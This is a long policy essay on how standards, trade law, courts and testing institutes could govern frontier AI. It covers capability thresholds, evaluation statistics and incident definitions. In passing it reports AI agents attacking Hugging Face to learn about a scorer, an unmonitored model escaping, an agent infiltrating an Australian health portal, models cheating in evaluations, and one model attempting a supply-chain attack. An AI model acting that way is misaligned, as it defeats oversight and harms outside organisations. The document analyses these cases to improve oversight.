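A legislature can also make a standard mandatory by naming it in a law, as the United States did with ASTM F963, the toy-safety standard. When ASTM revises F963, the new edition becomes mandatory after 180 days unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission decides that the revision does not improve safety. The law stays up to date without another vote in Congress, but a private association can change what toy makers must do, and the agency has only a short time to object. If a law instead names one dated edition, the legislature keeps control, but the requirement slowly goes out of date. Choosing between these approaches is harder for AI because AI tests go out of date much faster than rules about small parts in toys.

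California's SB 53 refers to standards much more loosely. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. The law does not name a standard, but it requires the developer to follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer writes in its framework that it will follow a particular testing standard, that promise becomes enforceable. The drawback is that a developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

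### World trade rules

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade puts pressure on governments rather than companies. Article 2.4 directs governments to base mandatory technical rules for products on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete. A parallel provision covers standards bodies. A rule that follows an international standard and serves a recognised purpose, such as safety, is also presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

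Governments may depart from the standard where it would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety or national security, but this exception has limits. European rules reserved the name "sardines" on tinned fish for a single species, while an international food standard allowed Peru to sell another species under names such as "Peruvian sardines". Peru won its WTO case in 2002 after showing that the international standard was an effective and appropriate way to meet Europe's aims. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the complaining country has the burden of proving this.

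If another government challenged the EU over EN 18286, it would have to show the same for ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission could point to the mismatch that led it to ask for a separate standard. This is a plausible use of the exception, because the Act protects the health and rights of other people, while ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. The case for an exception would be weaker if the two documents differed mainly in wording and foreign companies had to pay for two audits of the same procedures.

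No detailed international standard exists for frontier models, so governments have none to depart from. The agreement also covers only goods, and a model that customers use over the internet may count as a service, for which the WTO's obligations on standards are looser. The agreement applies more clearly to an AI system inside a toy or a medical device.

A 2012 ruling also matters for standards that AI companies write among themselves. In a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the Appellate Body held that an international standardising body must be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. Mexico relied on a standard from an organisation that admitted new members by invitation only, so the standard did not qualify as international. ISO and IEC would probably pass this test. A group of frontier developers would fail it unless the group opened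 its membership, and if it failed, governments would have no duty under Article 2.4 to follow its standards.

Only governments can bring WTO cases, and the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that loses can therefore often block the ruling by appealing. The trade rules give officials a reason to look at international standards first, but they are unlikely to force a government to accept a safety standard it considers too weak.

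### Buyers and courts

Public buyers can require a standard sooner than legislatures can. A health ministry that wants an AI assistant for its hospitals can require ISO/IEC 42001 certification in the tender, and every bidder then needs a certificate. Since 1996, US law has required federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies where practical, instead of writing their own. The WTO's separate agreement on government procurement, which binds only the members that have joined it, favours international standards in technical specifications.

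Buyers can require only what someone can check, and a management system certificate does not cover a frontier model's dangerous capabilities. A ministry could write its own testing conditions into the contract, but few ministries have the expertise. A developer can also decide that one customer's contract is not worth the work of complying. Procurement works best when many public buyers set the same requirements.

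Courts get involved after something has gone wrong. In a negligence case, the injured party has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and a published standard is useful evidence of what reasonable care involves. A hospital attacked with the help of an AI model might argue that the developer had skipped a test recommended by a widely used standard, and the developer would need a good explanation. The hospital would also have to prove that the omission led to the attack, which may be the harder part if the attacker could have used another model.

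Following a standard is not a complete defence. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm after missing the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. A frontier developer that meets a weak industry standard could also be held liable if a better test was available and affordable.

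European law has a similar limit. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder had bought gravel that was covered by a harmonised standard, but it swelled and damaged a new youth centre in Dublin. The EU's Court of Justice held that the presumption attached to the standard did not decide whether the gravel was of merchantable quality under Irish sales law. A company that follows a standard can therefore satisfy the regulator and still lose a lawsuit brought by a customer.

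### American audit laws and Australia's plan

Some governments are now legislating on who checks developers. In the United States, California has a law on a registry of AI auditors and Illinois has a law on audits. A registry helps customers and officials find auditors and, if registration has conditions, exclude incompetent ones. It does not by itself oblige a developer to hire an auditor. A duty to undergo audits creates demand for auditors, but it can produce superficial work if the developer is free to choose the cheapest. The two approaches would work better together.

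Neither approach defines what a company must do to pass. Until a standard for frontier models exists, the obvious thing to audit a developer against is its own safety framework, but such an audit cannot show that the framework's commitments are sufficient.

Australia's plan goes further but is not yet law. On 10 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate mandatory "Australian AI Standards" for frontier AI companies operating in the country. Despite the name, these would be legal duties rather than standards in the ISO sense. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's account of the announcement, lists six proposed duties:

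- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from the company's models
- allow independent evaluation of the models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- maintain and publish a safety and security framework
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The security duty would cover development, so it could apply to models used only inside a company, depending on the final wording.

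On the same day, the government published the recommendations of a review into an OpenAI agent's infiltration of an Australian government health website, including a portal for Medicare statistics. It called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate. It accepted all 18 recommendations, including one to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving AI agents. A parliamentary committee had already recommended each of the six duties in a letter of 12 October.

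The government has not published a draft bill or a starting date. Piper Alderman notes that the government has yet to define a frontier AI company, a serious risk or a notifiable incident. It has also not decided how much access evaluators would get to a company's models, or whether the information in an incident report could be used against the company that sent it. The committee had proposed restricting such use. Companies will report more openly if they have some protection, but generous protection could shield a company from the consequences of its carelessness.

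The sixth duty raises the same problem as the toy-safety standard. If companies have to respond to updated standards, somebody has to decide which updates count. If the regulator adopted every update published by an international committee or an industry body, those organisations would be changing Australian companies' legal duties. To review each update instead, the regulator would need staff who can judge the tests.

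### Who should write the details of the law

Critics of the European system object that private organisations end up writing law. The Court of Justice strengthened this objection in *James Elliott Construction*, where it held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. It built on that ruling in 2024 in *Public.Resource.Org*. Two non-profits had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three of them on toys, and the Commission had refused in order to protect the standards bodies' copyright. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people need to be able to find out what the law requires of them.

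According to the European Commission, this reasoning covers a standard only once the Official Journal has cited it. Drafts and minutes have no legal effect, so in its view the ruling does not give the public access to them. EN 18286 has met the citation condition since October 2026, but iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still lists it as a PDF for purchase. The ruling gives people a right to request a standard from the Commission but does not oblige the standards bodies to stop selling it. A job applicant who wants to know what the maker of a recruitment tool had to do can therefore buy the standard, or request it from the Commission and wait.

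European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho turned again to how EU standards for AI are drafted on 27 November 2026, when she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The usual reply to the critics, which the European Commission also gives, is that writing such documents takes industry expertise. This is convincing about drafting but less so about what public officials can do, because the Commission also says it has enough expertise to review the results. For AI, it decided to use its own staff instead of the outside consultants who often assess harmonised standards. In February 2025, about a dozen officials examined all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

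Checking a draft standard takes fewer people than writing one, so the Commission can be competent to check drafts and still need help writing them. The Act does allow it to issue its own common specifications when standards are late or inadequate, for example because they fail to protect fundamental rights. Under the recitals, however, the Commission should first consider whether a delay is due to the technical complexity of the subject (European Union, 2024). This is reasonable, since officials would face the same technical difficulties as the committee.

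A public office organised the Code of Practice, independent experts wrote it, and anyone can read it for free. It was ready within a year of the final Act, while the first harmonised standard took two years. The Code was faster partly because it did not need national votes, and it has less legal force. But it weakens the claim that technical rules for AI have to come from a private committee.

The stronger defence of the standards bodies is that they finance part of their work by selling documents, and experts' employers pay for most of the drafting time. If the EU made every harmonised standard free and paid independent experts to write it, the public would have to cover both costs.

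## What a safety standard for frontier models has to specify

A safety standard for frontier models can draw on plenty of existing material. ISO 31000 gives general guidance on managing risk, and ISO/IEC 23894 adapts it to AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers have frontier safety frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice has a chapter on safety and security. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the ISO documents with five company frameworks, stage by stage. It finds that the ISO standards have a thorough procedure but were not designed for frontier AI, while the company frameworks name specific dangers and tests but often omit the reasoning that links a test result to a risk.

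They recommend combining the two. Several of the 23 authors work for organisations that develop or promote standards, so one would expect them to reach this conclusion, but anyone can check the comparison against the documents. The comparison covers the frameworks as they stood in 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, and OpenAI is rewriting its own.

### Which risks count

ISO 31000 describes how an organisation should search for risks, by considering possible causes, events and consequences and the gaps in its own knowledge, but it doesn't list the risks themselves. Developers mostly start from a list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind also has a predefined set of risks, and added harmful manipulation to it in September 2025.

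The Code's safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also requires a structured search for others. OpenAI covers the same four in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for specific regulatory obligations. The framework's list of risks is longer than the one the company uses for its own decisions.

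A list of risks tells testers what to look for, and the rule for adding risks to it also matters. According to Ziosi and colleagues, OpenAI includes a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Requiring risks to be measurable is questionable because it excludes dangers that nobody has built a test for yet.

A standard must also specify what to compare a model with. OpenAI considers marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. Suppose each new model makes a certain attack 10% more likely than the models already on the market do. No single release looks serious, but after ten releases the attack is about 2.6 times as likely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) avoids this problem in its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons by suggesting a comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023. A standard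 could easily include a fixed date like this.

### How much risk is acceptable

ISO defines risk criteria as the terms an organisation uses to judge whether a risk is significant. Some industries express these criteria as numbers. Aviation, for example, allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Frontier AI developers generally describe a scenario they want to avoid and the capability that could cause it, but they don't estimate how likely the scenario is.

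A hypothetical calculation shows why the risk from a model is hard to quantify. Suppose that 50 groups a year try to make a biological weapon and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. On average, one attempt would succeed every 200 years. If a model raises each group's chance to 1 in 1,000, one would succeed every 20 years. Tests on the model can help estimate this increase, but not how many groups will try or how often the developer's safeguards will stop them.

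A numerical limit for AI would therefore depend on guesses, but a capability threshold depends on the same ones, since a developer that sets one has implicitly judged the risk below it to be tolerable. Ziosi and colleagues want developers to justify their thresholds in terms of likelihood and severity, and to show that the same level means a similar risk in different areas. This seems right even if the estimates are poor, because outsiders can dispute a guess only if the developer has written it down.

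Simeon Campos and colleagues made a more detailed proposal in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). A developer would first set a risk tolerance, preferably as a number, and then translate it into pairs of measurements. One measures a danger, such as the model's score on a hacking test, and the other measures a safeguard, such as how often a filter stops harmful requests. If the danger score passes a certain value, the safeguard score must reach a corresponding value. These pairs are easy to audit but hard to derive from the risk tolerance, and deriving them requires the same missing data.

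### Capability thresholds in practice

The Code requires each signatory to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above what the model can do now. Each signatory chooses where to set the tiers and must justify its choice, so two signatories can comply with quite different tiers.

Anthropic's lowest weapons threshold covers a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI gave this description in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level. In September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had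 reached it. Both thresholds describe the right kind of danger, but another laboratory would have to decide for itself what "significantly", "many" and "hardened" mean before applying them.

More precise wording does not solve the problem at once. A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds, on AI that speeds up AI research, if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because research has been automated. Readers of an early version couldn't tell whether this meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the speed of progress. Anthropic now explains that it means two years' progress in one. For example, if progress normally brings a ninefold gain each year, the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The company revised the threshold again in July 2026 and acknowledged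 that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Why test conditions must be fixed

ISO 31000 recommends using several methods of analysis but does not prescribe any. The company frameworks rely mainly on model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. The Code also calls for risk modelling, monitoring after release and, in most cases, outside evaluators.

A test result depends partly on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's abilities, so a developer can get a reassuring result by testing badly unless a standard sets a minimum effort. In 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, though it thought the effect was probably small. Google DeepMind's framework calls for testing a model together with the tools and software that customers are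 likely to add.

The number of runs matters just as much. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. One model finished 3 of 10 runs, and a later version finished 6. Suppose a standard set the threshold at a 50% success rate. The earlier version appears to be below it and the later one above it, but ten runs are too few to tell. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result:

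| Result | Exact 95% interval | Is 50% ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | about 7–65% | No |
| 6 of 10 | about 26–88% | No |
| 30 of 100 | about 21–40% | Yes |
| 60 of 100 | about 49.7–69.7% | No, but only just |

The results do not even establish that the later version is better. If both versions had a true success rate of 50%, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 26% of the time. Ten runs would settle the question only if they produced at most one success or at least nine.

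A standard has to define what counts as a success, because more runs will not resolve a disagreement about that. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The larger figures are also extrapolations, because METR has few tasks that long. If a standard set a threshold at 40 hours, a working week, the scoring rule alone would determine whether the model had crossed it.

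How a standard should score cheating depends on the purpose of the test. A customer who wants working software should count it as failure. But when the purpose is to measure danger, a model that gets around the test may have shown the ability that causes concern, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face to learn about a scorer.

### Safeguards

ISO calls this stage risk treatment. The organisation chooses its measures, justifies them, checks that they work and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, on safety in standards, it should first make the design itself safe, then add guards, and only then warn users. This order is hard to follow for language models because developers do not yet know how to train a model that reliably refuses every harmful request. They therefore depend heavily on guards, such as filters on questions and answers, limits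 on who may use a model, and staged release. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 23894 rarely mentions such measures.

Anthropic used to list the controls it would need at each future level of capability. It now considers such lists "overly rigid" and recommends that a developer make a strong argument that the risk is contained. For its most demanding thresholds, it recommends security at roughly level 4 of the five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 4 is meant to withstand most attacks by well-resourced states. Anthropic stops short of promising to reach that level regardless of what its competitors do.

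The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI now requires monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computation they need. A competitor that doesn't monitor its runs can use that computation to build a better model. Monitoring is therefore a good candidate for a common standard, and an auditor could check fairly easily whether it was switched on.

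### The decision, and Anthropic's pause pledge

A standard has to specify what a developer may do after a given result, and who decides. Meta's 2025 framework has three outcomes: stop development, do not release, and release. Microsoft assesses the risk both before and after adding safeguards, as Guide 51 recommends. Under the Code, a signatory may proceed only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. ISO 31000 separates the managers who are accountable for a risk from the body that oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision and then inform the board.

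Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company withdrew the pledge. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

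Under the current version, whether Anthropic promises to delay depends on its competitors. If it has a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. In other situations it may pause but has not promised to. OpenAI's framework has allowed something similar since 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall risk does not increase.

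Critics see the change as a broken promise. A participant in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some observers now consider all such commitments by AI labs worthless.

That goes too far, since Anthropic still publishes detailed reports that could embarrass it. But the critics are right that the old rule was useful mainly because it was supposed to hold even when it became hard to follow. Anthropic's argument about competitors fairly describes a prisoner's dilemma, and it was equally true in 2023, when the company made the pledge. If a company can drop a rule once competition makes it hard to follow, the rule does little to solve the dilemma. A standard that several developers have adopted is harder to abandon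 because none of them can rewrite it alone.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those used in the nuclear and aviation industries. Under the proposal, the decision comes before a model is finished, which the July attack suggests is the right time. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework for them.

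### Reporting and review

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months on its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those already analysed. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold, although its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its shareholders, can also request a review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and get 30 days to comment publicly. About once a year, another outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were sound.

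Under the Code, a signatory sends the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on serious incidents, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894 explicitly deals with incident reporting, according to Ziosi and colleagues, so a standard should follow the Code on this point.

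ISO's documents are stronger on review because they call for an organisation to keep improving its risk management, whereas most frameworks commit a developer only to updating the text. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It logs every change, so readers can follow them, but its board can still weaken a threshold shortly before a model reaches it. A standard could prevent this by holding each model to the version in force when its training run began.

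### A sample clause

The following clause shows how a standard might turn a cybersecurity threshold into something an outside laboratory can test. The numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model can take over a company network without human help. |
| Task set | An independent laboratory builds five simulated networks of at least 30 steps each, keeps them secret and replaces them every year. |
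| Permitted tools | The model has a command line, common security software and 100 million tokens per run. It has no internet access, and the developer removes its training to refuse. |
| Number of runs | 100, with 20 on each network. |
| Scoring rule | A run succeeds if the model completes every step. If the model cheats, the laboratory closes the loophole and repeats the run. If it cannot close the loophole, the run counts as a success. |
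| Resulting action | The model reaches the threshold unless the upper end of the exact 95% interval is below 50%. The developer then may not release it, or connect it to the internet internally, until an independent reviewer accepts the safeguards. |

Under this clause, a model stays below the threshold only if it succeeds in 39 or fewer of the 100 runs. If the two versions in the British test kept their success rates, the earlier one would stay below the threshold and the later one would reach it. The clause puts the burden of proof on the developer, because an uncertain result counts as reaching the threshold. If the rule instead required the lower end of the interval to be above 50%, the later version, with 60 successes, would probably stay below the threshold. The choice between these rules depends on who should bear the risk of an uncertain result, which can't be decided by statistics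 alone. The interval is also somewhat too narrow, because 20 runs on one network provide less information than runs on 20 different networks.

Experts could reasonably object to nearly every line. An attacker can try again, so a 50% threshold may be far too high. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But a real company may notice the first attempt, whereas simulated networks often have no staff watching for intruders. A limit of 100 million tokens makes results comparable but underestimates a model that can use more, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Secret tasks are harder to train for, but other researchers cannot check their quality.

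There is even disagreement about whether to measure particular dangers at all. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress. It measures how well a model predicts text:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(each token, given the text before it)

Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower values mean better prediction. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to over 45%. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain log-perplexity until they could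 monitor their models well enough.

Perplexity is a single number that reflects general ability, so it might indicate dangers for which nobody has written a test. But Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief objects that scores from different laboratories are not comparable, a problem Pachocki acknowledges. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki also concedes other weaknesses, including that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without changing its perplexity. A perplexity limit would therefore not account for this extra reasoning, and neither do legal thresholds based on training compute.

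OpenAI's leaders endorsed the idea on 30 November. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the leaders want to use perplexity alongside other evaluations and to base the first threshold on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. That is more sensible than using perplexity alone, but OpenAI has not proposed a value or a date for the first threshold.

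### Would an early standard preserve bad tests?

These disagreements are a reason to wait before standardizing tests. If a committee had fixed a test in 2023, developers might still be using it, and regulators might be treating a pass as evidence of safety. Anthropic's experience with its own rules is the best evidence for this worry. Its first policy specified tests in advance, required them every three months, and called for a sixfold safety buffer between a model's current abilities and the threshold. The company dropped these requirements in October 2024. It explained that predefined tests can miss new risks, its most accurate tests changed often, and the three-month deadline made its teams test frequently instead of improving their methods. It also found that its techniques could not support confident predictions about the buffer.

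But the fixed rules also made failures easier to identify. Because the policy set a deadline and a buffer, Anthropic could report that one round of tests was three days late and that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. An auditor could not find comparable failures under a rule that only asks for a strong argument. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's" and suggests that third parties should judge the arguments, but those third parties would need criteria of their own.

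Process standards only partly avoid the problem, because a developer can meet a general duty to test by using an obsolete test. Under such standards, companies choose their own tests, and the tests the largest developers use may become the norm without any committee having examined them.

Some parts of the sample clause would go out of date sooner than others. The simulated networks might be too easy within a year, and the token limit might be outdated soon after. The rules on reporting intervals, counting cheating and testing without refusals do not depend on the current generation of models, so a committee could settle them now. It could give the task set and the 50% figure an expiry date, after which a pass would not count until someone reviews them. A poor test would then do harm for a year or two, which is a smaller risk than letting each developer decide how many runs are enough.

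## How government testing institutes and joint declarations feed into standards

Deciding how many runs are enough, or how to score a model that cheats, takes people who have run such tests many times, and some of them work for governments. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency best known for measurement. The US center was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026 because an executive order told US agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, but it still tests the same systems.

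### From a test to a standard

An institute that wants its method to become a standard first has to use it and learn what distorts the results. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also found that raising the limit on how much computation an agent may use changes the agent's measured ability and how fast frontier capabilities appear to advance. Both findings appear in *Updates on AISI's work*. A standard for such tests would have to specify the limit, or two laboratories could report different abilities for the same model.

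The institute then publishes the method, as the British institute did with its testing software, Inspect, in April 2024. Developers and researchers comment on it, and other institutes try it on the same model to check whether they get the same result. Finally, somebody submits a draft to a standards body, which follows its procedures for national votes. An institute needs nobody's consent for the steps before submission, which makes them fast but also means that a published method has only the institute's authority behind it.

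Government guidance on AI security has already become a formal standard. In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI and took it to ETSI, which turned it into a technical specification and then, about a year after the code, into the European standard EN 304 223. The standard sets out what developers should do to protect their systems. Experts had agreed on much of this for years, but test methods for dangerous capabilities are less settled. Singapore has come closest to standardising them with its ISO/IEC project on benchmarking and red teaming, which is still a proposal.

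A shared method would also leave open what counts as safe. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot currently "act as a 'certification' function". Testing has improved since the institute wrote that in 2024, but it still cannot certify that a model is safe, because nobody can list every way a model might cause harm, and one that does well on every test could still be dangerous.

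### Three ways to involve the institutes

In 2024 Fort proposed three arrangements for involving the institutes in standards work. She rated each for responsiveness (how fast it could write and revise standards), legitimacy (whether others would accept its standards) and technical expertise.

| Arrangement | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of allied countries write standards together | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds, test methods |
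| The United States and China negotiate, perhaps with the allies | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response plans |
| Institutes advise their countries' members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology, interfaces |

The allied group would consist of the eleven signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a statement from the 2024 AI summit in South Korea. They include the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU. Fort expected such a group to move quickly because its members broadly agree on values, and thought other countries might copy its standards. She also expected resistance from China and from traditional standards bodies that would lose their leading position.

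The main aim of the talks between the United States and China would be to build trust. Fort suggested starting with plans for incident response and recovery, which might build that trust and set a minimum level of safety in both countries. She identified American suspicion of China's role in international organisations as the obstacle.

The global arrangement needs the fewest new structures. ISO admits one body per country, so an institute could not join SC 42 directly, but it could advise its national standards body or have one of its scientists nominated as an expert. Fort thought this could make it harder for industry to dominate the committee. Institutes also don't rely on income from selling documents, so they can publish their work free of charge.

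The ratings are Fort's judgements. In the last column of the table, the forum with the most countries gets vocabulary and interfaces, although frontier models have little need to work together, while a small group of mostly rich countries sets the safety thresholds. To address this imbalance, Fort proposes that the groups work in parallel and that the allies later submit their drafts to SC 42.

Of these arrangements, the allied one has partly come about. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. This is close to Fort's list, except that Kenya has joined and Germany and Italy take part only through the EU. China is not a member. In July 2026 the network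 completed its first guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to test but sets no thresholds, and there is no public sign that the network has submitted it to SC 42. The network's new name no longer mentions safety, which fits because its members can agree more easily on how to measure a model than on what to do about the result.

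### NIST's zero drafts

In 2025 NIST began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", which are full texts of possible standards, written with public input before any committee has started work. NIST then offers each draft to a standards body as a starting point, and the committee can change it as it likes. The first topics included documenting models and datasets, and testing and evaluating AI systems.

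The idea addresses the slowest part of the process. ISO and IEC projects spend far more time on drafting and meetings than on ballots, and a good first text could shorten the drafting considerably, though not the voting. The idea also allows people who could never attend a committee for three years to comment, but only before the national delegations begin to negotiate.

The drawback is that whoever writes the first draft frames the discussion. Other countries may be reluctant to start from an American draft, especially on testing, because most of the leading developers are in the United States. They can reject it or propose another, but many delegations have few experts, and for them amending a complete draft is more realistic than writing their own.

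### A definition of an AI incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. CAISI developed the document with the NSA and CISA. A task group of NIST's consortium, which includes outside experts, gave feedback, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The White House had asked for such work in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and NIST held a workshop on it in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

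The practices are voluntary, and their most useful contribution to a future standard may be their definition of an "SI control incident". The National Law Review summarises this as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so an agent obeying a command that a criminal hid in a web page is an ordinary security incident. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

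The July attack fits the definition, because nobody had told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. The message board that an OpenAI team noticed in late May would probably count as a near-miss. A recognised name for such events might have helped the warning reach people who understood it.

The definition will be harder to apply early in an investigation, because it depends on the incident's cause. OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and before then the break-in looked like the work of an outside intruder. A reporting rule based on this definition would therefore need a reporting period that begins before the developer knows whether an attacker was involved. The definition also needs examples or a scale for "significant", or two companies will count incidents quite differently.

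A lawyer who belongs to NIST's consortium predicts in the National Law Review that the practices will become the benchmark for reasonable conduct. This is plausible in the United States, where a court can treat published guidance as evidence of what a careful company does. The document would then have some legal force without a vote in any standards committee.

Testing institutes need such practices too. The British institute publicly reported that agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. One of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that others will install. The institute later described changes to its security. The incident is a reason to write rules on how to test safely as well as how to test well.

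### How to measure uplift

CAISSI's next document covers how to measure uplift, the additional ability a person gains from using a model. On 24 November 2026, CAISSI opened a 90-day public comment period on the first public draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Evaluators usually measure uplift by giving one group of people a task with the model and a similar group the same task without it.

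Such experiments test whether a model's knowledge is useful to a non-expert, which a quiz for the model does not. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It may know a lot of biology and still be unable to help a beginner in a laboratory. Righetti suggests that evidence such as a randomised trial with non-experts could persuade policymakers.

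Best practice for uplift trials has to cover both how results are reported and how many people take part. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5 of 100 beginners complete a harmless laboratory task without the model and 12 of 100 complete it with the model. The developer could correctly report that the success rate rose by seven percentage points, and a critic could correctly say that it more than doubled. But the approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from −1 to +15 points, so the result is consistent with the model making no difference. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 3 to 11 points. A developer that prefers not to find uplift can therefore run a small trial and truthfully report no significant effect.

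Large trials are expensive and slow, and developers may have replaced the model by the time one ends. A standard could accept a smaller trial but require the developer to assume the upper end of the interval when choosing safeguards. This requirement would reward larger trials.

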